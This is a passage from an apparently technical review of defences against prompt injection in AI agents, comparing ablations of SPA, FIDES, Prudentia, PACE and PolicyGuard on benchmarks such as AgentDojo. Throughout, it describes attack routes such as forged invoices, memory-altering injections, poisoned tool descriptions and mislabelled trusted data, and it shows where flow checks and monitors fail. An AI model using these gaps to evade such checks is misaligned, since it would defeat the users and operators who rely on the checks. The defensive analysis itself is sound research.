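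The flow check removed 45% of the benign utility measured without it when the tools were real, and 52% when they were abstract. The second figure understates the loss because of the scoring defect: five Banking tasks pass without any action, which adds 4.7 points to an abstract arm's score. If those tasks passed in both abstract arms, the remaining utility was about 9.4% without the flow check and 2.0% with it, a loss of nearly four fifths. These percentages rest on a handful of tasks, so the exact loss is uncertain, but they don't support the idea that abstract tools reduce the share of utility lost to flow control.

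The flow check rejected about 53% of runs, but benign utility in the arms with real tools fell by only 24 points. So more than half of the rejected plans either would have failed anyway or belonged to tasks that count as passed even when the agent does nothing. Counting rejections would overstate the utility lost to the check by a factor of two.

The ablation measured the drawbacks of abstract tools but not their protective benefit, because the attack put its text in tool results and abstract mode is meant to protect against text in tool descriptions. A fair test needs attacks in tool descriptions, and probably a better matching stage. SPA considered at most three installed tools for each invented one and discarded any below a fixed similarity score. No Travel task succeeded in either abstract arm.

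### What the plan itself contributes to SPA

All four arms plan first, so the differences between them don't measure what the frozen plan contributes. Girrens and Wang suggest that the four successful attacks in 949 runs show that plan-first isolation is a robust first barrier. They may be right, but the result would be the same if GPT-5.4-nano seldom obeyed injected text even without that isolation.

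This is a serious possibility because the related models GPT-5.2 and GPT 5.4 rarely followed injections in tests by Shavit and by McCauley and colleagues, even without a defence. A nano model is probably easier to attack than either. Still, without a defence it could follow 30% of the injections in AgentDojo or only 1%. The plan's contribution would be large at 30% and barely measurable at 1%.

The missing arm is an ordinary agent with the same model, tools and tasks that chooses each call after reading the last result. It would also show how much the plan reduces utility. DRIFT's strict planner lowered benign utility by 20 points with GPT-4o-mini, and SPA's 53.0% is consistent with a loss of that size or with no loss. About a fifth of the runs with real tools and no flow check never reached execution, and an ordinary agent might have recovered from some of those failures.

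Even with that arm, the two studies would measure slightly different components. DRIFT's agent reads untrusted text and then has to stay within the plan, while SPA's planner never reads the text and a quarantined model extracts values from it. A comparison between SPA and an ordinary agent would therefore measure the combined effect of the plan and the quarantined model. An intermediate arm could keep SPA's plan but let the planner see each result and revise the remaining steps.

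### AgentDojo-MQ and stored results

AgentDojo resets the agent after every request, so it cannot test an attack that arrives in one request and takes effect in a later one. Girrens and Wang built AgentDojo-MQ to test such attacks. They mapped by hand which results each of the 97 tasks passes from one step to the next, and a program used these maps to split each task into two to five turns. GPT-5.4 wrote a user message for each turn, and the researchers reviewed the messages. The injected text is present from the start, and each task is scored once, after the last turn.

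Between turns, SPA stores results with their labels. The planner for a later turn sees a description of each stored result, such as "an amount and an account number from Acme's invoice", but not the contents. To use the contents, the plan must include a step that fetches them, and they keep their original label. One extra arm removes this protection by showing the planner the stored values.

| Arm | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
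|---|---|---|---|
| Real tools, no flow check, stored values shown | 65.9% | 66.8% | 0.6% |
| Real tools, no flow check | 62.5% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Real tools, flow check | 35.3% | 33.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstract tools, no flow check | 12.6% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Abstract tools, flow check | 9.7% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The pattern matches the single-request results. The flow check caused a drop of 27.2 points with real tools and 2.9 with abstract ones, and about 76% of abstract runs again failed at matching. The 0.2% in the flow-check arm represents two successful attacks. These appear to be the two Travel runs that Girrens and Wang report AgentDojo scored as successes even though SPA had rejected the plan.

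Agents with real tools completed more tasks in the multi-turn version, 59 instead of 51 without the flow check and 32 instead of 27 with it. Shorter plans may be part of the reason, which would fit DRIFT's finding that strict plans do badly beyond two calls. But the user's messages in the multi-turn version also state the intermediate goals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of plan length or memory.

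Hiding the stored values did not stop planners from using them. With real tools and no flow check, later plans fetched an earlier result in 95.4% of the cases where one existed. The figure for the abstract arm without a flow check was 87.5%, but its earlier turns had usually failed and stored nothing. If cases with no stored result count as failures, the figures fall to 80.1% for real tools and 12.5% for the abstract arm.

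Showing the stored values raised benign utility by 3.4 points overall. The agent completed four more Banking tasks but four fewer Travel tasks, and two of the Travel failures came from badly formatted plans. Attack success rose from three runs to six. This increase is not evidence of harm, because the exact McNemar test cannot give a p-value below 0.25 for a difference of three. The result is also weak evidence of safety, because the attack text was not written to be stored and influence a later plan.

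Girrens and Wang did not combine visible values with the flow check, and SPA's labelling rule suggests that doing so would be unsafe. SPA gives any constant in a plan the same trust as the user's request. A planner that could see a forged account number might copy it into the payment step instead of fetching it from storage. The number would then lose its untrusted label, and the flow check would approve the transfer.

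## Provenance labels and flow checks: FIDES

FIDES checks each tool call as it comes up, using labels that it updates as the agent reads, whereas SPA approves or rejects a whole plan before anything runs. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with and without its checks, alongside two simpler agents, so their results show how hiding data and checking flows affect each other.

### How labels combine

FIDES gives each piece of data labels that record whether it is trusted and who may read it. Text derived from several sources is trusted only if all of them are, and its permitted readers are those allowed to read every source (the intersection of the sources' reader sets, written ∩).

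A language model can draw on anything in its context, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of the whole context. Once a stranger's email enters the context, FIDES labels every later call the model proposes as untrusted.

Reader labels can stop a leak even when there is no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has emailed Alex sales figures. Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet allowed to see them, has also emailed Alex. After the agent reads both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could reply to him without approval.

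The formal guarantee covers only the values the agent passes to tools. Someone who can see which tools it calls, and in what order, may still infer something about secret data.

### One task under three planners

If part of a tool result has a lower trust label than the context, FIDES stores that part in a variable to keep the context trusted, as in Willison's Dual LLM pattern. It checks each field separately, so the model may see a bank transaction's date and amount but not its description.

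A quarantined model's answer goes into a new variable, with the combined label of the context and everything the quarantined model read. The main model can also expand a variable, which puts the contents into its context and makes that context untrusted.

Costa and colleagues compare three designs that they call planners, though none writes a plan in advance. Suppose a user wants the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, and the agent may send a message only if it decided to do so in a trusted context.

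- The basic planner reads the emails, writes the summary and calls the messaging tool. The emails are in its context by then, so the check blocks the call.
- The variable-passing planner gets only the names of the variables that hold the emails. It could forward them whole, but it cannot summarise text it can't see. The tested version has no way to expand a variable, and its prompt tells it to stop in this situation.
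- FIDES asks the quarantined model for a summary and passes the resulting variable to the messaging tool. The decision to send came from a trusted context, so the check allows it.

### Attacks in the six arms

Costa and colleagues tested each planner on AgentDojo with and without checks, using GPT-4o and averaging over five runs. With checks, tools such as the payment tool run only if the agent chose the call in a trusted context. Most tools that send data can also run in an untrusted context if every recipient is allowed to read the data and the message contains no untrusted link.

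For payments, the check ignores the labels on the arguments, so an agent that decided to pay Acme before seeing the invoice could still pay a forged one. The FIDES results therefore don't reflect the security that a rule requiring trusted arguments would add, or the tasks it would stop the agent from completing.

| Successful injections | No checks, automatic count | No checks, corrected | With checks, automatic count | With checks, corrected |
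|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 160 | 152 | 18 | 0 |
| Variable passing | 12 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| FIDES | 23 | 21 | 3 | 0 |

The published total for the basic planner with checks is 20, but the counts for the four settings add up to 18. Costa and colleagues also write that almost all attacks succeeded against the basic planner without checks, but by their own counts only a third succeeded in Banking and 57% in Slack.

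Strict hiding and the checks were each enough alone, so both have a Shapley value of 76. Full FIDES without the checks let 21 attacks through because the model could expand a variable and then obey what it read. The simple tool filter let through about as many, at 20.

The corrected counts come from manual inspection, which found three kinds of doubtful success:

- AgentDojo counts one Slack attack as successful when the agent calls the tool for inviting a user, even if the check stops the call.
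- Some attacks do only what the policy allows, such as adding a calendar event with no other participants.
- One Travel attack makes the agent recommend a particular hotel in its answer, without changing any tool call.

Only the first is strictly a scoring error. In the other two, the attacker got the result they wanted, and a travel company might well care about planted recommendations. All 14 automatic successes against variable passing with checks were in Travel, where these two kinds of attack occur. The zeros in the last column mean that no attack broke the policy, which the software should guarantee if the labels are right.

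### What the checks cost in completed tasks

The checks affected benign utility very differently in the three designs. Each cell below gives the score without checks, then with them.

| Setting | Basic | Variable passing | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% → 37.0% | 47.5% → 48.0% | 63.5% → 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% → 73.0% | 43.0% → 44.0% | 50.0% → 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% → 37.5% | 57.4% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 52.5% |
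| Slack | 93.3% → 20.0% | 38.1% → 35.2% | 63.8% → 47.6% |
| Tasks completed, of 97 | 79 → 40 | 45 → 44 | 59 → 50 |

In Banking, checks lower the basic planner's score by 61.3 points, the variable-passing planner's by about one point and FIDES's by 12.5 points. The interaction between checks and strict hiding is half the difference between the first two losses, or +30.1 points. The same calculation with FIDES in place of variable passing gives +24.4 points.

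Despite these large positive interactions, hiding data lowers scores when there are no flow checks. Variable passing loses little to the checks because untrusted text never enters its context, but hiding had already cut its Banking score from 98.8% to 57.4%. When the checks are enforced, hiding recovers some of the tasks that would otherwise be lost. Replacing the basic planner with FIDES lowers the Banking score by 33.8 points without checks but raises it by 15.0 with them. In Slack, the same change lowers the score by 29.5 points without checks and raises it by 27.6 with them.

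Travel is the exception. Many of its tasks use tools that are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so the checks did not reduce the basic planner's performance, while GPT-4o's mistakes with variables still reduced FIDES's.

FIDES's losses of 9 points in Travel and 12.5 in Banking could be partly noise, because its scores without checks had a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs in both. The basic planner's losses in Banking and Slack are far too large for noise to explain.

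Checks also reduced FIDES's utility less when an attack was present. Utility under attack fell by about 2 points in Banking and 3 in Slack, and rose from 56.1% to 64.0% in Workspace. A blocked call returns a message to the agent, which can then go back to the user's task.

### Task types and stronger models

Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 tasks by how much the agent needs to know about untrusted data. In 26, it can pass the data along unread. In another 51, a quarantined model has to read the data, but the sequence of tool calls stays the same. The remaining 20 are data-dependent, so the agent must see the data. With checks on, FIDES should be able to complete the 77 tasks in the first two groups, which is a rough upper limit on how many it can complete.

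| Setting | Pass along unread | Quarantined model reads | Agent must see | Ceiling | FIDES with checks, GPT-4o | FIDES with checks, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 | 95.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 | 90.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 | 56.3% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 | 57.1% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES came close to the ceiling in Banking and Slack but remained far below it in Workspace and Travel, where most tasks need no more than a quarantined query. With GPT-4o, FIDES often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. In one Slack task, it fetched the list of channels even though the user had named the channel, which unnecessarily made its context untrusted.

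The same classification exposes errors in how AgentDojo scores user tasks. Variable passing should complete at most 26 tasks, but without checks it got credit for about 45. In Travel it scored 43%, although every task there requires reading untrusted data. Manual inspection showed that the agent sometimes guessed a highly rated hotel without seeing the ratings. In a Banking task about a New Year's gift, it correctly assumed that the only transaction on 1 January was the gift. Other tasks count as complete if the agent does nothing. The checks do not block these successes, which makes strict hiding look more useful than it is.

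These lucky successes mostly disappeared with o1. Variable passing scored 2.0% in Travel and no more than 29% anywhere, probably because o1 followed the instruction to stop when it could not see the data. Costa and colleagues write that variable passing performed well with o1 on tasks that involve reading, but every Travel task involves reading.

FIDES completed more tasks with o1 than with GPT-4o, both with and without checks. With checks, FIDES completed about 60 tasks using o1 and 50 using GPT-4o, while the basic planner completed 44 and 40. The checks reduced FIDES's total by about 15 tasks with o1, compared with nine with GPT-4o. A likely reason is that o1 was better at expanding variables when a task required it, and the checks then blocked the next step. The published attack results cover only GPT-4o.

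### When a person can approve blocked calls

So far, the comparison has been with an agent that acts without human approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that deployed agents often ask a person before any consequential action. They measured how many tasks an agent completes with unlimited approvals and how many it completes without needing any.

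| Model | Basic, unlimited approvals | FIDES, unlimited approvals | Basic with flow checks, no approvals | FIDES, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 56.3% | 38.4% | 50.3% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 64.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 75.7% | 42.5% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 78.9% | 43.4% | 57.1% |

A basic GPT-5 agent that had to ask about every consequential call completed 35.1% of tasks without approval. Adding labels and checks raised this to 43.4%, because the agent then had to ask only about calls that broke the policy. This is 8 points higher than for an agent that must always ask, but 29 points lower than for one that never has to.

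Hiding data also reduced task completion less with newer models. With unlimited approvals, FIDES's completion rate was 15.9 points below the basic planner's with GPT-4o, but 6.6 points above it with GPT-5. The interaction between hiding and checks shrank from 13.9 points to 3.6. Much of the interaction in the original six arms may therefore reflect GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. The prompts may explain some of GPT-5's gain, since FIDES's prompt is longer and includes general advice that the basic planner's lacks, such as to follow the user's formatting requests.

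Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the agent about the labels and policies. The agent is supposed to explain why it needs to expand a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents, which marks them as trusted. If an email lists ten to-dos, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. Completion without approvals rose from 57.1% to 72.7% with GPT-5 but fell from 50.3% to 42.5% with GPT-4o. Prudentia adds these features at the same time, so the results do not show how much each contributes.

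Endorsement also creates a new risk. If the user approves an email without noticing an instruction hidden in it, the system treats that instruction as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would catch every such attack, so their study doesn't measure how often people would miss one.

### Prompts tuned on Workspace

Costa and colleagues tuned the system prompts for GPT-4o on Workspace tasks and reused them everywhere else. This could favour FIDES over the basic planner, but it doesn't affect the comparison of the same planner with and without checks.

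With GPT-4o and checks, FIDES completed 10.6 more tasks than the basic planner. Workspace accounted for 8.8 of those, and the other three settings, with 57 tasks in total, for 1.8. With o1, FIDES led by 6.6 tasks in Workspace and 9.4 in the other settings. Tuning may explain much of FIDES's advantage with GPT-4o, but it doesn't explain the advantage with o1 well.

### Two abilities added at once

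FIDES extends variable passing with quarantined queries and the ability to expand variables. Without checks, the two together brought about 14 more completed tasks and 21 successful attacks. The attacks probably came from expansion, because a quarantined answer stays hidden in a variable until the model expands it.

An arm with queries but no expansion would test this. With checks on, it might complete more of the tasks that don't require the agent to see the data, since a single needless expansion can block every later payment. Prudentia's results are consistent with this. On tasks with a fixed sequence of calls, it completed up to 25 points more than FIDES without approvals, which Kolluri and colleagues attribute to fewer needless expansions. The new arm would also need a revised prompt, because the variable-passing prompt includes an instruction to stop when the agent needs to read something.

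### Labels taken from the benchmark

AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. The labels therefore could not miss any of the benchmark's attacks. This is a fair test of whether the software enforces its policy, but it leaves out the risk that someone labels the data wrongly.

One Banking task shows what such a mistake could look like. The user asks the agent to change the password if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES labeled transaction amounts as trusted because no attack in the benchmark alters them, although at a real bank an outsider can choose how much to send. With the checks on, the agent saw an unusually large amount and changed the password.

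The effect on benign utility could be positive or negative. Trusting the amounts let the agent finish that task. But marking a whole field as untrusted treats a colleague's email like a stranger's, even though mail servers can often authenticate the sender. In one Workspace task, the agent failed to find the right password-reset link because it couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones.

In practice, developers and service providers assign the labels. According to Microsoft, GitHub's connector for agents labels content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This would miss malicious text copied into a private repository. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the version of FIDES that the company released for its Agent Framework in May 2026 treats data from unlabelled tools as trusted and public.

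Hiding and the trust check both depend on labels, so a missing label disables both. Neither can make up for a label that wrongly marks an attacker's text as trusted, even though the two looked like backups for each other in the six arms. The released version has separate switches for hiding and policy enforcement, so researchers could repeat the comparison with labels written by someone who hasn't seen the attacks, and again with some labels removed.

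## Request-based checks: all eight combinations in PACE

FIDES checks a tool call mainly against the labels on what the agent has read. PACE, a system from October 2026, has a similar check and a second one that starts from the user's request. Its developers tested all eight on/off combinations of three parts of the system, which is enough to calculate every main effect, interaction and Shapley value.

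### The three parts

Path confinement (P) follows the data. PACE records where each value came from. When the agent proposes a call with an unsafe effect, such as a payment, P looks for paths from untrusted or protected data, through the call's arguments, to that effect. It then finds the cheapest set of links to cut. The developers prove that there are only two candidates:

cost of the cut = min { cost of blocking the call, total cost of cutting every argument that such data reaches }

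Removing an argument counts only if the agent would have made the same call without it, which a deployment can rarely guarantee when a model chose the call. In practice, P therefore blocks the call, even if it is the legitimate payment to Acme.

In capability and effect verification (C), software turns the user's request into a capability, which here means a permission limited to a purpose and to certain resources, arguments and amounts. The model's output cannot widen this permission. C then lists the effects of each proposed call and applies nine tests, including whether the permission covers the effect and whether the call stays within budget.

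*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes a related check, in which a planning model writes down the expected calls after seeing only the user's request and the list of tools. If someone has tampered with a source the user told the agent to rely on, that system treats the harm as a result of the user's own trust and does not try to prevent it. The forged Acme invoice is such a case.

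Boundary adaptation (B) acts when PACE carries out a decision, and can repair a call instead of refusing it.

P and C often disagree, so PACE also has a combiner that settles the outcome. The experiment switches the combiner on and off together with C. With a few exceptions, the outcomes are:

| | C accepts the call | C rejects the call |
|---|---|---|
| P has no objection | The call runs | PACE refuses |
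| P blocks the call | The combiner can restore the call | PACE refuses |

### The experiment

The developers ran 1,167 cases from eight benchmarks with Qwen-3.8-27B, which they hosted themselves. All eight arms used the same wrapper, decoding settings and judge. The results for the arm with all three parts came from the records of an earlier run of the whole system on the same cases.

Each arm ran once, with a single seed. *PACE* gives no confidence intervals for these results and does not claim that any component's effect is statistically significant.

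The published AgentDojo percentages below correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 198, for both utility and attacks, so the utility figures probably measure utility under attack.

| Parts switched on | Successful attacks | Attack success | Tasks completed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 37.4% | 152 | 76.8% |
| P | 0 | 0.0% | 27 | 13.6% |
| C | 0 | 0.0% | 128 | 64.6% |
| B | 66 | 33.3% | 152 | 76.8% |
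| P and C | 0 | 0.0% | 129 | 65.2% |
| P and B | 0 | 0.0% | 27 | 13.6% |
| C and B | 0 | 0.0% | 131 | 66.2% |
| P, C and B | 0 | 0.0% | 133 | 67.2% |

### Two parts that each stop every attack

In an add-one comparison, P and C each achieve the whole reduction of 37.4 points on their own, while B achieves 4.0. In a leave-one-out comparison, the measured contribution of each part is zero because the other two still stop all the attacks.

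The Shapley value averages over the six orders in which the parts could be added. Each cell below is the number of attacks that stop succeeding when that part is added.

| Order | P | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, C, B | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| P, B, C | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| C, P, B | 0 | 74 | 0 |
| C, B, P | 0 | 74 | 0 |
| B, P, C | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| B, C, P | 0 | 66 | 8 |
| Mean | 35.7 | 35.7 | 2.7 |

Dividing by 198 cases gives means of 18.0 points for P, 18.0 for C and 1.3 for B. P and C have equal means because they are interchangeable in these results, and whichever comes first gets nearly all the credit.

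B's share may be due to chance. It comes from a difference of eight attacks, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value above 0.05 if three or more attacks succeeded only with B on.

In AgentSys and DRIFT, most of the apparent overlap between components came from measuring in percentage points. In PACE, P and C really do overlap, at least for these attacks, since all 74 failed against P alone and against C alone. But no attack succeeded in any arm with P or C, so the results cannot show whether one would catch harder attacks that get past the other. Even if the 198 cases were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.5%.

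Components are often only partly redundant. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests three layers of defence in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Filtering retrieved passages contributes 0.435 on its own but 0.148 when the system already screens answers, because both layers deal with the same poisoned passages.

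### What each part does to completed tasks

P and C have the same measured effect on attacks, but P reduces utility far more. P alone cut completed tasks from 152 to 27, a fall of 82%, while C alone cut them by only 16%. If each component blocked attackers' calls at the same rate as it lost users' tasks, indiscriminate blocking could explain about 61 of the 74 attacks that P stopped, but only about 12 of those that C stopped.

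Adding C to the bare agent lowers utility by 24 tasks (12.1 points), but adding it to P raises utility by 102 tasks (51.5 points). The gain occurs because the combiner restores calls that P had blocked.

The Shapley values for utility are −31.1 points for P, +20.6 for C and +0.9 for B, which add up to the full system's loss of 9.6 points. C's value is positive because C undoes damage that P does. Without P, there is no such damage to undo, and an operator who installs C should expect to lose tasks.

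This also breaks the common assumption of diminishing returns, that a component adds less when more of the others are present. Liu counted 183 violations in the 32-arm experiment on prompt components and concluded that choosing components one at a time is unreliable.

### Whether P matters once C is on

P hardly changes the results when C is present. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 128 tasks with C and 129 with P and C. On the 60 AgentDyn cases, it completed 22 tasks and let one attack through in each arm.

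The call records from the full system's AgentDyn runs show why. PACE examined 6,647 calls. P proposed cutting 5,842 of them, and C accepted 6,190, so C must have accepted at least 5,385 (92%) of the calls P proposed cutting. Those runs used no rewritten arguments, so P could affect a call only by blocking it, and the combiner could overrule the block.

P's block is therefore final in the arms without C, but in the arms with C it is a proposal that C can override. P's Shapley value of 18.0 points averages its contribution across both kinds of arm, but the whole value comes from the arms without C.

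*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) studies a similar problem in a gateway that screens tool calls and sends borderline inputs to a classifier. The classifier received 7,453 of the 25,000 test prompts. Switching it off changed 12, 135 or 674 decisions, depending on how the gateway then handled those prompts. The decisions differed on only 152 prompts when the classifier's answer was fixed at "malicious" rather than "benign", so no classifier in that position could affect more than 152 decisions. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one changed 16 decisions.

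They also surveyed 19 layered defences. Sixteen measured the contribution of their parts by removing or isolating them, and none tried a fixed answer.

The same test would work for PACE. With C on, one arm would fix P's output at "block" and another at "no objection". If the two arms gave nearly the same results, better path analysis could not improve the system, because the combiner would override it. This limit on improvement would be less exact than in the gateway, since an agent's later calls depend on what happened to its earlier ones.

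### Does effect verification carry most of the security?

*PACE* concludes that C accounts for most of the security. The table gives the Shapley values, calculated from the published rates, for the benchmarks on which some attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded against the full system on these benchmarks, so each row adds up to the undefended rate, apart from rounding. The table omits WASP, a web-browsing benchmark, because its two groups appear to have only 12 cases each, so one case would move a rate by 8.3 points.

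| Benchmark | Undefended attack success | P | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 37.4% | 18.0 | 18.0 | 1.3 |
| AgentDyn | 25.0% | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| InjecAgent, base attacks | 14.7% | 7.2 | 7.7 | −0.1 |
| MCPTox | 5.2% | 2.2 | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| PASB | 41.4% | 3.7 | 39.1 | −1.4 |
| MSB | 24.8% | 5.7 | 7.0 | 12.1 |

C is far ahead on only one benchmark, PASB. If all six rows count equally, C accounts for 58% of the total reduction. Without PASB, which has 58 cases, C accounts for 44% and P for 42%. These totals are crude, because the benchmarks define a successful attack differently, but they show how much the conclusion depends on PASB.

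The evidence better supports the narrower claim that C stops about as many attacks as P on most of these benchmarks, stops more on PASB, and loses far fewer tasks.

### Why only C helps on PASB

*From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PASB, which tests personal assistants that run on OpenClaw. PASB includes ordinary indirect injections and four kinds of attack that try to read or change a marker stored in the assistant's memory.

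Twenty-four of the 58 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, 18 against P alone and none in any arm with C. The 24 were probably all memory attacks, because on the full benchmark no indirect injection succeeded against the same undefended model, while 62.5% to 85% of memory attacks did. P also reduced utility on the indirect-injection tasks from 100% to zero.

One likely reason is that the attempts to change memory, according to Wang and colleagues, use direct prompt injection, in which the attacker's words arrive in the user's input rather than in a tool result. P checks for data from untrusted or protected sources, so it may find no path to block. C checks whether the request covers a change to memory, and the request does not.

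That answer depends on keeping the attacker's words out of the request. PACE's software builds the permission without reading any injected text, which is possible in a benchmark where the attack text is known. If a real user pasted the same words into a message, C might treat them as part of what the user wanted.

### Benchmarks on which B matters

MSB tests attacks through tools connected by the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking agents to outside software. B alone stopped every MSB attack, while 4.5% succeeded with C alone and 7.1% with P alone. In every arm without B, between 53.8% and 61.5% of the attacks at the stage where the agent calls a tool succeeded. Those percentages match seven and eight successes out of 13, so B's lead over C depends partly on a very small group of attacks.

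The developers credit B mainly with preventing needless refusals, and results on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, support this. The refusal rate was 99.3% with C alone and 1.6% with both C and B, and no attacks succeeded in either configuration.

But B also reduced refusals from 42.2% to 0.8% when no defence was on. P and C blocked nothing in that arm for B to repair, so B must also change something else about how the agent runs. The 42.2% is strange, because the same undefended model refused only 0.16% of requests on the full benchmark. Some of B's apparent benefit may come from correcting a problem specific to the ablation's setup.

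### Benchmarks with nothing left to measure

Attack success was zero in all eight arms on two sets of cases, ASB and the enhanced attacks in InjecAgent. Because of this floor effect, no part could lower the rate further, so these results don't show whether any part is effective.

Chance cannot explain the floor on ASB. On the full benchmark, attacks against the same undefended model succeeded between 13% and 89% of the time, depending on the type of attack. Even at the lowest rate, 280 cases should have produced about 37 successes.

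The utility scores also suggest that something went wrong. Six of the eight arms, including the undefended one, completed none of the 280 tasks, although the undefended agent completed 30% of the tasks in the full benchmark. An agent that cannot finish any user task may be unable to finish an attacker's task either. The developers confirmed that the zeros came from the benchmark's own scorer but did not find the cause. Until someone explains the zeros, ASB's 280 cases, almost a quarter of the total, provide no evidence about any component's security.

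### C contains several mechanisms

Switching C on adds the permission, the list of effects, the nine tests and the combiner all at once, so the experiment cannot show that comparing calls with the user's request is what stops the attacks.

While preparing an adaptive test, the developers ran an audit that gives some reason for doubt. They applied the authorisation test to the attacker's calls in all 629 pairs of user task and attacker goal in the 2024 version of AgentDojo. It rejected the calls in 375 pairs. In the other 254 (40%), the user's permission was broad enough for the calls to pass. The share that passed was largest in Slack (66 of 105 pairs), followed by Banking (84 of 144).

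C still stopped all 74 attacks that had worked on the undefended agent. Either most of those attacks fell outside the user's permission, or other tests in the bundle stopped some of them. An arm with only the authorisation test would help distinguish these explanations.

The combiner should also have its own switch. The combiner has nothing to restore when P is off, so it cannot explain C's security in the C-only arm. When P is on, it probably accounts for nearly all of C's apparent gain in utility.

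### The version with formal guarantees

PACE's developers prove that, in its certified version, no recorded path from protected data to an unsafe effect can complete. The proof assumes, among other things, that the records cover the path and that the software carries out the cut. The protection holds only if PACE blocks the call or cuts every argument that the data reaches, so restoring a blocked call removes the protection.

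All the experiments used a different version, in which the combiner can restore blocked calls and repaired calls run without a second check of their effects. Some reversible calls that send nothing out can also run after failing the authorisation or budget test. A restored call must still pass C's nine tests, but the guarantee about paths no longer applies to it.

The difference affects utility. The certified version keeps P's blocks and adds C's refusals, so it would probably complete no more tasks than P alone, which completed 13.6% on AgentDojo and none on AgentDyn. The zero is unsurprising because *AgentDyn* includes at least one helpful third-party instruction in every task, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. Nobody has published results for the certified version, and its utility can't be inferred from that of the tested version.

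### A larger loss than on the full benchmark

The full system also loses more utility in the ablation than in the main results. On the 60 AgentDyn cases, the agent completed 40 tasks without a defence and 20 with all three parts. On the full set of 560 cases, utility with the same model fell only from 63.4% to 60.5%. The developers acknowledge that their overall finding, a loss of at most three points, does not hold for the ablation cases.

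Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. The full system completed 339 of the 560 cases. If 20 of those were among the 60 ablation cases, it completed 319 of the other 500, or 64%, compared with 33% in the ablation. The undefended agent did slightly better on the 60 cases than on the full set, so those cases are not harder in general. Either they are unusually hard for PACE, or the setup or scoring differs in some way.

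The discrepancy is smaller on AgentDojo, where utility falls by 9.6 points in the ablation and 2.9 on the full benchmark. The ablation is still useful for comparing arms that faced the same cases, but its utility losses are not reliable estimates for other tasks.

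## Following company procedure in conversation: PolicyGuard and LeanGuard

Most of the experiments so far tested whether agents resist planted text. Measuring whether they follow company procedure through a conversation requires different tests. A service agent may have to verify a customer's identity, offer certain options and get explicit consent before it changes a booking. These steps take many messages, so a component that checks them needs access to the earlier messages from both the customer and the agent.

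### τ²-bench and success in all four trials

The main studies of this kind of adherence use τ²-bench, which Barres, Dong and colleagues introduced in *τ²-Bench* (2025). A language model plays the customer, following a written scenario. The agent's system prompt contains the company's policy, and its tools let it read and change a simulated database. There are 50 airline tasks and, in the versions used below, 114 each for retail and telecom. Telecom customers have their own tools, such as the airplane-mode switch on a simulated phone, so the agent must talk them through some steps. Software checks the final state of the database, and some tasks also have conditions on what happened in the conversation.

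The simulated customers also make mistakes, so some failed tasks are not the agent's fault. Barres and colleagues found that the customer had a 40% error rate in the original retail tasks and a 12% rate of critical errors. In telecom, the rates were 16% and 6%.

Studies often report pass^4, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all four of four trials. More generally, if an agent completes c of n trials of a task, that task's score is

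pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k),

which is the chance that k trials picked at random from the n all succeeded. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. This measure rewards consistency. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would average 90% in single trials but only 66% on pass^4.

### A verifier that reads the conversation

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, June 2026) places a second model, the verifier, between the agent and every tool that changes the database. Before each call to such a tool runs, the verifier reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool, which GPT 5.4 generated from the policy in advance. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent feedback on what is missing, such as the customer's answer to the offer of insurance.

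Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which turns the policy into fixed Python checks in advance. ToolGuard's checks examine a tool call's arguments and can look up records, but in this experiment they had no access to the conversation. Kang and colleagues classify 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements as impossible to check from the arguments alone. This figure overstates ToolGuard's disadvantage, because ten of the 29 need only a record lookup, such as whether a ticket is basic economy. The other 19 depend on the conversation.

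The table shows how many airline tasks each agent completed in all four trials. In a refusal task, the customer wants something the policy forbids. In an action task, the agent has to make a permitted change and follow the required steps. The last column gives average success in a single trial.

| Agent | Guard | All 50 tasks | 24 refusal tasks | 26 action tasks | Single trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
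| GPT 5.4 | None | 23 (46%) | 18 | 5 | 64.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 26 (52%) | 21 | 5 | 57.5% |
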